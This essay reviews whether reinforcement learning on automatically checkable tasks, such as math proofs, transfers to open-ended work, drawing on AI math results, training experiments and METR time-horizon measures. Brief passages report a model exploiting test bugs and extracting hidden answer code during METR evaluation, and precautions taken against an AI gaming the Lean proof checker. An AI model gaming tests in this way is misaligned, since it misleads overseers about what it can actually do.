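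The team had deliberately avoided Lean because, as Alexander Wei explained in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, people can reason informally about much more of the world than they can formalize. Brown added that in other systems, OpenAI used or planned to use the same techniques for long thinking, grading and running several lines of work in parallel. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said that the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and a model that came second in a programming contest. This supports the claim that the method was general, although the programming contest was also scored automatically.

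However, a proof still has a right answer. Written proofs lack two of Jason Wei's five properties, because they are slow to check and hard to check in large numbers. But they have the property that matters most here, since experts who read a proof carefully nearly always agree on whether it is correct. They can also point to the line where it fails, which is seldom possible with a policy memo. Alexander Wei came close to conceding this when he called mathematics a good proving ground because it is "fairly objective" and contrasted it with poetry, on which readers disagree more.

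"Hard to verify" can mean slow to check or impossible to settle. Brown's comparison with AIME suggests that he meant slow to check. In that sense his claim was true, and it was important because most reinforcement learning for reasoning had until then relied on answers that a program could check at once. But learning from slow checks doesn't show that a model can learn where there is no agreed standard.

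OpenAI's silence about the training makes the result harder to interpret. Gary Marcus asked how the model differed from earlier ones, what data it was trained on, how much each problem had cost and how far the results would transfer to other sciences. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had disclosed none of this. *AIs score top marks in mathematics* (Wilkins, 2025) found some mathematicians cautious for similar reasons. If the model was trained on a great many graded proofs, its score shows that OpenAI had found a way to grade one more kind of task. The score would be strong evidence of transfer if the model was trained on other things instead. Brown's statement that this wasn't "an IMO-specific model" fits both possibilities, since a general model can also be trained on many proofs.

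Sequoia's interviewer asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else. Alexander Wei replied that the team had worked on general techniques for reinforcement learning and was excited to use them in other domains. He was describing the method and didn't say that skill at mathematics carries over, so OpenAI would still have to train on those other domains.

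### From contests to research

In the same interview, Alexander Wei described an "intimidating gap" between contests and research. An IMO problem takes a strong student about an hour and a half, while he estimated that a real research breakthrough takes about 1,500 hours. He thought the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions each with a million-dollar prize, were "still very far away", because whole fields of mathematicians had spent lifetimes on them.

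General models closed much of the gap within 14 months. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the first solution of a fairly famous problem by a language model to May 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on a Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5, a general-use model from Anthropic, to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about polynomials (*A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Smithsonian magazine). In August Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. A month later an internal OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium problems by proving that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, sometimes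 predict infinite speeds.

These results support OpenAI's belief that general models could do serious mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about its "hard-to-verify" techniques, because other companies got similar results and the problems could still be checked. A computer can test a counterexample about polynomials with routine algebra, and Lean certified the Navier-Stokes proof, as Scientific American reported. To measure what the 2025 techniques contributed outside mathematics, OpenAI would have to compare how models trained with and without them perform there. Hsu said in 2025 that the techniques weren't in GPT-5 and would come in later models, but those models have also changed in many other ways.

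AI labs still build specialized systems for mathematics. Lean's project timeline records that Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Nexus in May 2026, along with its proofs of nine problems posed by Erdős. But general models can now do advanced mathematics too, and one of them produced the most famous result.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says how closely the prime numbers follow a smooth pattern. Let π(*x*) be the number of primes up to *x*, and Li(*x*) a standard estimate of that number, the integral of 1/log *t* from 2 to *x*. One form of the hypothesis is that, for some constant *C* and all *x* from 2 upwards,

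$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{Li}(x)| \le C\sqrt{x}\,\log x$$

There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The logarithmic integral, the usual estimate, is too high by about 38,000, which is small compared with a million, the square root of a trillion. Mathematicians had checked many such cases, but a proof has to cover every *x*. In its original form, the Riemann hypothesis says that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line.

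In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude's first published attempt had failed to prove the hypothesis but had produced a new partial result, showing that a larger share of the zeros must lie on the line. According to TechSpot, the staff's input was mostly encouragement such as "keep going". James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said that the problem had needed a new idea and that the result seemed to provide one.

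An expert, Levent Alpöge, guided the successful attempt. In the account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he was trying to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof is based on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related but easier hypothesis about the number of solutions to equations in finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there are at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros with derivatives, but it is hard to say what the derivative of a whole number would be.

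Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, one for each repetition. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another. Alpöge singles out Claude's suggestion to use √*X* lifts for a weighted count of primes up to *X*, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. He expected this line to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

The timeline that Mowshowitz summarizes runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035, and Tao had recently suggested 2050.

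Alpöge says he chose the direction and recognized a promising analogy, while Claude did most of the technical work and had some of the decisive ideas. His description is the main evidence for who did what. He works for the company that makes Claude, but mathematicians rarely have reason to understate their part in a famous proof. The August attempt is weak evidence that his guidance mattered, because the later attempt could also build on what OpenAI had published in between.

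### Checking the proof and understanding it

Alpöge released only the Lean code, so confidence in the proof depended on checking that code. Andrew Sutherland of MIT found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden extra assumption. Rubinstein found the same, and a checker independent of Lean's kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran their checkers on an exported list of the raw proof steps, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

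That last precaution reflects some people's fear that an AI model under pressure to produce a proof might exploit a bug in Lean instead. Breitner hadn't seen any AI agent do this without being asked to. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and that version passed Rubinstein's checks with six different kernels.

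Lean settled whether the hypothesis was true without showing why. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI models, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen intermediate claims that it did not prove outright. Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect that "a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them. Williams reports that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains ideas that are useful elsewhere.

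The same split had appeared before. Alexander Wei called the style of OpenAI's 2025 proofs "a little atrocious", although Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reports that IMO graders found most of Gemini's easy to follow. In August 2026 Alpöge announced another major result, on six-dimensional spheres, in a paper of nearly 100 pages that he had written with Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid described the paper to Quanta Magazine as "so poorly written". Clear explanation and fruitful ideas are open-ended parts of mathematics, and Lean can't score either. These examples show that a system can reach the highest level on the part of a subject that has a verifier without reaching it on the rest. They don't prove that models are incapable of good exposition, and OpenAI's team said it hadn't worked on readability.

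### Why transfer remains undecided

With the move from AlphaProof to Claude, a model that finds a counterexample in algebra can also draft letters. This answers an old criticism that sceptics could make of AlphaZero, that each win produced a machine useless for anything else. The newer systems are general, though much of their breadth probably comes from text, as it did for GPT-3. The case for general methods is also stronger, because reinforcement learning worked first with Lean checking the proofs and then with an undisclosed way of grading written proofs.

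Mathematics can hardly test transfer, the spread of skill from checkable tasks to everything else. If skill spread freely, general models trained on many checkable tasks would become excellent mathematicians. They would also become excellent mathematicians if it hardly spread at all, because laboratories would still train them heavily on mathematics, where problems are plentiful and checks are reliable. Both theories predict the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof isn't evidence for one over the other.

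The jump from contests to research looks more like transfer, and it surprised even the people who had built the contest models. But both are mathematics, and outsiders don't know how much research mathematics the models had practised. Williams raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still "struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime AI safety advocate, drew an alarming conclusion from the proof without assuming any such transfer. He expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. If he is right, AI research could accelerate even if the same models never became good at tasks that are hard to test, such as planning a wedding.

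## Does training on checkable tasks improve other skills?

Small experiments can show whether skill spreads beyond mathematics, though proving the Riemann hypothesis can't. Toner asks how much progress in automatically graded areas will "spill over into strong performance on other tasks". If it spills over a lot, labs can keep training on mathematics and programming, and their models will improve at other tasks with little extra training. Otherwise, labs must find a way to train on each kind of work.

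Toner already sees some spill-over. Reasoning models have learned to notice mistakes and go back, and to split problems into parts, and both habits are useful far outside mathematics. But commercial products are poor evidence because companies publish so little about their training. Deep Research, OpenAI's web research tool, earned strong reviews and runs on a model trained heavily on mathematics and code. OpenAI also trained it on browsing tasks with reinforcement learning, so Toner can't tell whether the earlier training made browsing easier to learn or whether OpenAI had simply found a way to grade browsing at scale.

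Researchers can isolate the effect of training on mathematics with a controlled experiment. They test an open model on many tasks, train a copy of it on mathematics alone, and run the same tests on the copy. Because the copy practised only mathematics between the tests, any real change in its programming or conversation skills must come from that training.

### Training on mathematics, testing on everything else

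*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a set of 47,000 mathematics problems. The researchers trained one copy with RLVR for 140 steps, rewarding only correct final answers. They trained another by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers. As examples, they used a larger Qwen model's solutions to the same problems, keeping only those that reached the right answer.

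| Benchmark | Base model | After RLVR | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics and science. The RLVR copy also improved at programming and kept its other skills, while the SFT copy lost many of them. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the SFT copy's answer was full of words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long calculation. The SFT copy ranked the next word or piece of a word differently from the base model at 158 points in its answer, compared with only 14 points in the RLVR copy's answer. RLVR probably does less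 damage because the model learns from answers it wrote itself, so training changes how it writes less.

To compare many models, Huan and colleagues defined a transferability index. For each benchmark they take the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the base model's score. They average these gains within a group of benchmarks and then divide by the average for mathematics:

$$\text{index} = \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tasks}}{\text{average relative gain on mathematics}} \times 100$$

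The RLVR copy's relative gains on four mathematics benchmarks were 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, averaging 175.9%. Its gains on four benchmarks that need little reasoning were 182% on CoQA, 14% on spotting false statements, 9% on common sense about time and 1% on IFEval, averaging 51.6%. The index is therefore 51.6/175.9 × 100 = 29.3. It is positive when the other skills improve along with the mathematics and negative when they decline.

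The sign of the index is more informative than its size. CoQA accounted for 88% of the gain in this example, because the index uses relative improvement and the CoQA score nearly tripled, from 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA the index would be 4.6. A small gain in mathematics also inflates the index, because the formula divides by that gain. A second SFT copy, which imitated shorter solutions, improved so little at mathematics that its index for other reasoning tasks was 741.5, although it got worse at programming.

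Huan and colleagues also calculated the index for 15 more models, nearly all of which other teams had trained. On tasks that need little reasoning, the index was negative for all nine SFT models and positive for five of the six RL models. These models differ in many ways besides the training method, but the pattern is consistent with the controlled experiment.

### The same problems, two different models

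A larger experiment makes RL's advantage look less dependable. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, for 200 steps on 48,000 problems from Huan's collection. They then tested both models on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. On eight of them, one model's score rose while the other's fell.

| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
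|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling other programs) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| WildJailbreak (handling harmful requests) | 29.4 | 21.0 | 27.3 | 25.6 |

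Some of the eight differences are under one point and may be chance, but those on planning, common sense and tool use are large. Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, whereas Qwen was a base model. Gemma also gained only two points on MATH500, so it had less new skill to carry over. The comparison shows that nobody can infer the effect on other tasks from the training problems alone, but it doesn't show which of these differences between the models mattered.

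Even for Qwen, Cheng's results differ from Huan's. Qwen's IFEval score rose slightly in Huan's experiment but fell by almost seven points in Cheng's. On ACPBench, the base model scored 10.7 in Huan's experiment and 54.3 in Cheng's. That benchmark accounted for most of the RLVR copy's index of 79.6 for other reasoning tasks, so much of the apparent transfer to planning may have come from how Huan's test parsed the base model's answers.

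A model's score can fall because it has changed how it responds, even if it hasn't lost the ability being tested. In one ToolUse question, the model had to request five facts about axolotls from another program. The original Qwen made one correct request. After its mathematics training, it made the same request but then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, which the benchmark counts as a failure. SFT produced more extreme cases. Both models scored 0.0 after SFT on HaluEval, which asks for a yes or no. Guessing would score around 50, so they must have stopped giving their answers in the required form.

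### Reweighting strategies the model already has

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating choosing a strategy for a problem from carrying it out. In their mathematical model, a language model has a fixed collection of strategies and a probability of choosing each one. RL raises the probability of strategies that solved the training problems and lowers the probability of the others, but it doesn't add new strategies.

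This change carries over to a new task according to how similar the model's internal representation of that task is to those of the training problems. The strategies that solved the most training problems, with similar problems counting for more, become the favoured ones. If training continues to its limit, the model uses only the favoured strategies, in the same proportions to each other as before. A strategy is valid if it solves the new task, so assuming the model carries out valid strategies without error, its chance of success becomes

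$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{success}) = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{favoured and valid})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{favoured})}$$

Suppose a model chooses strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and mathematics training favours A and B. These two had a combined probability of 0.8, so A rises to 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, B rises to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and C falls to 0. The effect on a new task depends on which strategies solve it:

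| Strategies that solve the new task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| C only | 0.2 | 0 |

The same training therefore helps with one task, harms another and makes a third impossible. Two models trained on the same problems can change in different ways because they began with different preferences or differ in which tasks they represent as similar. In this account, SFT is riskier than RL because it favours only the strategies in its examples, while RL favours every strategy that works.

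Cheng and colleagues looked for such a shift in real answers. They collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after the mathematics training, and had another language model sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, half of the original answers sorted the numbers and used an efficient search, and the rest used two other methods. After training, all 16 used the efficient search.

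However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that none of the 16 original answers to that question had used. This could mean that training created new strategies, but 16 answers are too few to tell, because a strategy that a model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers in 44% of cases.

The account explains how the same training can produce both gains and losses, but so far it has mostly done so after the fact. To predict the effect on a new task, researchers would need to know which strategies solve it and which training problems the model represents as similar to it. Without that information, the account is compatible with almost any pattern of gains and losses.

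### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

Reweighting could still produce impressive results, but if that is all RL does, the base model limits what RL can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for that limit using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* answers is correct. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. With a large *k*, pass@k therefore includes problems the model can solve but rarely does.

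In one experiment, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Practised problems, one attempt | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training almost tripled the model's success rate on new problems when it had one attempt at each, but the original model solved more of them when both had 256 attempts. After step 150, most of the improvement was on the problems the model had practised. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in several model families and in programming and visual problems. On the 2024 AIME, one original model could solve 23 of the 30 problems. Its RL-trained version could solve 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. The researchers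 concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

Yue and colleagues contrast reinforcement learning (RL) on language models with AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving with no obvious ceiling. They argue that a language model starts from what it learned by predicting text, and that most of its attempts stay close to that text. If they are right, labs can't assume that RL will take language models as far beyond their starting point as it took Go programs.

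One objection to pass@k is that it also counts lucky guesses. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible AIME answers has a 64% chance of hitting the right one in 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an answer only if the reasoning behind it is also correct. On this stricter measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every *k* up to 1,024.

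Rewarding only the final answer can also improve reasoning that the verifier doesn't check. Suppose half of a model's answers use sound reasoning. Sound reasoning gives the right result 90% of the time, and unsound reasoning 30%. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Under GRPO, answers with sound reasoning get an average training weight of (0.9 − 0.6)/0.49 = +0.61, and the others get −0.61. Training strengthens sound reasoning as long as it produces right answers more often than unsound reasoning does.

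The reply weakens Yue's result in mathematics without refuting it. Wen and colleagues used a model to judge which reasoning was correct and checked some of its decisions by hand, but such judges make mistakes. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the untrained model's correct answers to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. For five of the six clear cases, they found at least one answer with valid reasoning. Guessing also can't explain the crossover in programming, because an answer there must pass a set of tests.

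Later results are mixed. After Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen on mathematics, the number of problems it could solve in 1,024 attempts fell from 27 to 25 on the 2024 AIME and rose from 23 to 25 on the 2025 AIME. Each change came from only two problems, and three of those four had just one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts, so chance could easily have produced both changes. Cheng and colleagues also cite experiments by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which much longer training widened the range of problems a model could solve.

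In Cheng's own experiment, the range of problems the models could solve widened most clearly on BoxNet, a set of 100 planning puzzles about moving boxes. Mathematics training raised the number of puzzles Qwen could solve within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51. Gemma failed one puzzle in all 1,024 attempts before training and solved it in 749 of them afterwards. Gemma may always have had a tiny chance of solving that puzzle, but a user who asks once cares very little whether training created the ability or raised the chance of success from below 0.3% to 73%.

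Both sides could be right about different problems. RL mainly makes the model more consistent on problems the base model often solves, and may make its answers less varied. But when the base model almost never succeeds, a small shift towards a rare strategy can let it solve many new problems. Neither result sets a firm limit on what longer training or better exploration could achieve.

### From games to algebra

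Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between kinds of puzzle, including from games to mathematics, in *Reasoning Gym*. Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers, so a model never runs out of problems to practise on. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on one category each and tested them on others.

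| Practised | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Games | Puzzles like Chollet's ARC | 6.5% | 4.3% |

Training on games almost doubled the model's algebra score, which is surprising because the model hardly learned the games. After it practised some games, its score on a different one rose only from 0% to 3.3%. More likely, the practice taught it something simpler than skill at games that also applies to algebra, such as finishing its work and stating the answer in the right form. Scores on the ARC-style puzzles, which Chollet designed so that practice would help little, didn't improve.

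The gains here also depended on the model. After similar training on generated mathematics puzzles, the Qwen model improved by 9.7 points on the established MATH benchmark, while a Llama model of the same size from Meta improved by 1.1 points.

*General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) tested already trained language models on simple algorithmic tasks in programming languages that almost nobody uses. The models struggled, and the researchers concluded that the models' reasoning was tied too closely to their training data. This is a good test of how far skills extend, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RL because the researchers didn't compare versions of the same model with different training. The models they tested are also now old.

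### From mathematics to conversation

Almost all of these tests have answer keys, even the ones outside mathematics, so they provide little evidence about work that no program can score. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward*, came closer to measuring such work by testing replies to everyday requests. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. They trained one copy on mathematics with a verifier, and another on conversation with rewards from a model that predicts which replies people will prefer.

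| Benchmark | Base model | Mathematics with a verifier | Conversation with predicted preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (everyday requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (harder requests) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics clearly made the model better at conversation. But part of the rise in its AlpacaEval score from 4.3 must be due to its low starting point, since a base model often doesn't reply properly. DeepSeek-R1, which had a much higher score when its reasoning training began, gained fewer than six points.

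Transfer in the other direction was just as strong. The copy that practised conversation almost matched the other one at mathematics and programming, though its training used no answer key, and it improved far more at conversation. Its reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so the gain didn't come only from tidier answers. A preference model may reward sound reasoning, since people tend to prefer correct replies. The result undermines the idea that mathematics is a special source of general skill, at least for a small model early in its training.

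The size of that last advantage is uncertain because a judge model scores both conversation benchmarks, and it may share some preferences with the model that supplied the rewards. When Yin and colleagues used a different judge, the AlpacaEval scores fell to 8.9 for the mathematics copy and 21.9 for the conversation copy, but the order stayed the same.

Jacob Pfau guessed in an online forum comment that learning a hard-to-verify task by practising a related, easily verified one would take three to ten times as many samples as practising the task itself. Yin's results roughly fit this guess at low levels of skill. Practice on 1,000 conversation prompts gave a score of 34.8 on AlpacaEval, slightly more than practice on 5,000 mathematics prompts did. Extra verified practice seems to stop helping beyond that level. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size that another team trained with a verifier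 on 46 times as many questions, drawn from many subjects, scored only 30.3.

### Limits of the experiments

Nearly all the models in these experiments are small (1.5 to 32 billion parameters), and most training runs lasted a few hundred steps or fewer, while DeepSeek's main run took 10,400. Larger models might transfer more because they have more strategies to draw on, or longer training might make them more specialized. Leading companies also train on many kinds of task at once, which no experiment here reproduces. None of the researchers tested anything like choosing a research direction, which is very different from replying to everyday requests.

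Toner expects automatically graded practice to cover only a small part of what people want from AI. But she guesses it could make models such good learners that a few hundred or thousand carefully chosen examples would be enough to teach them each new kind of work. Most of these experiments don't measure that kind of transfer. To test for it, researchers would have to train a model on mathematics, then on something else, and see whether it learned the second subject faster.

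In one experiment of this kind, Yin and colleagues gave the mathematics copy the full conversation training and compared it with the copy that had practised only conversation. The mathematics copy scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard (80.3 against 79.4) but much lower on AlpacaEval (48.8 against 61.2). At this scale, practising mathematics didn't make the model better at learning conversation. Toner had in mind far more practice on checkable tasks than 5,000 prompts, and only a few companies could afford to run the experiment at that size.

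## Are leading models improving as fast on work that no program can score?

Outsiders can't afford to test Toner's guess, but they can see how the leading companies' finished models perform. If practice on checkable tasks also improves open-ended work, or if the companies have found another way to teach open-ended work, each new model should be better at both. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve".

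A model could be a year behind on open-ended work and still improve at it as quickly as it does on work a program can score, so a gap between the two doesn't contradict this claim. To test it, researchers have to measure the speed of progress on both, which is much harder than showing that a gap exists.

### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic sorted the tasks its staff gave to Claude Code, its programming agent, into four levels, from trivial to open-ended. In May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Another instance of Claude graded the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction.

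Anthropic calls a problem "open-ended" when it has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. In its example, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. Although nobody could have described the solution in advance, it was easy to check whether the jobs had stopped crashing, so a task can be open-ended in Anthropic's sense and still have an excellent verifier. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the open-ended tasks had one.

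The philosopher Toby Ord objects that models improve less on open-ended tasks than on well-defined ones, and may level off at a lower success rate. If the grading is sound, a 50-point rise counts against the claim that they improve less. It is weak evidence about where they will level off, because a success rate that will stop at 80% and one that will reach 100% can look the same on the way up. Percentage points are also a poor way to compare different kinds of task, since a rise from 90% to 98% is only eight points but removes four fifths of the failures.

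Anthropic also tested research judgment. It found 129 moments in real sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

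The choice of cases strongly favours the models, because each one is a known human mistake. A second researcher might also have beaten the first in most of them. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a fair contest, and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Assuming that figure holds for Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its suggestions more than half the time overall only if more than about 68% of the researchers' decisions were detours (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50), a rate at which researchers would get very little done.

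The comparison between models is more useful, since both were tested on the same cases. The 13-point improvement is probably real, although with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points. But the models compared and the judge were all Claude models, and judge models have known faults, including a tendency to favor answers that resemble their own. The decisions were also fairly small, about what to try next in an investigation that a person had already chosen. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment when it has to choose goals.

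Its evidence on code quality is weaker still. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and is now about as good, but not all staff agree.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measure of progress over time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

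$$\text{odds of success} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and β is 1. On a three-hour task, its odds of success are 4 to 1, which is a success rate of 80%. The rate falls to 50% on a 12-hour task and 20% on a 48-hour task.

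The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to about two hours for o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026). The doubling time has also shortened, from between six and seven months over the whole period since 2019 to 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), came out on 20 November. Citing an article in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

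The speed of this growth is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend after allowing for errors in the human times, including those for tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks that the model couldn't do.

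Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had run on the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

Anthropic's 76% looks high by METR's formula. The rise from 26% to 76% multiplied the odds of success by nine. If β is 1, a horizon that doubles every four months would have multiplied them by less than three over six months. Either Claude improved much faster at open-ended work than at METR's tasks, or something else changed, such as the problems engineers gave it or the way they worked with it. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the figures in the short term.

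### METR's tests of judgment

The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both results come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

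However, the same summary describes clear improvement. On designing evaluations, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being good enough to use.

METR (2026) had seen a similar contrast in June. Of METR's 38 hardest software tasks, Claude Mythos 5 solved some that no earlier public model had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". Its main evidence came from a numerically scored contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

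None of this gives a rate of progress to compare with the 3.6-month doubling time, because nobody can say how many doublings lie between "clearly below the bar" and "borderline above" it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks in general have this problem. A higher score usually means a better model, but a small gain in score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the reverse. Time horizons partly avoid the problem because hours are a real unit. Judgments of quality have no such unit, so they can't yet support either Anthropic's claim about a shared curve or the opposing claim by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan that the gap is growing.

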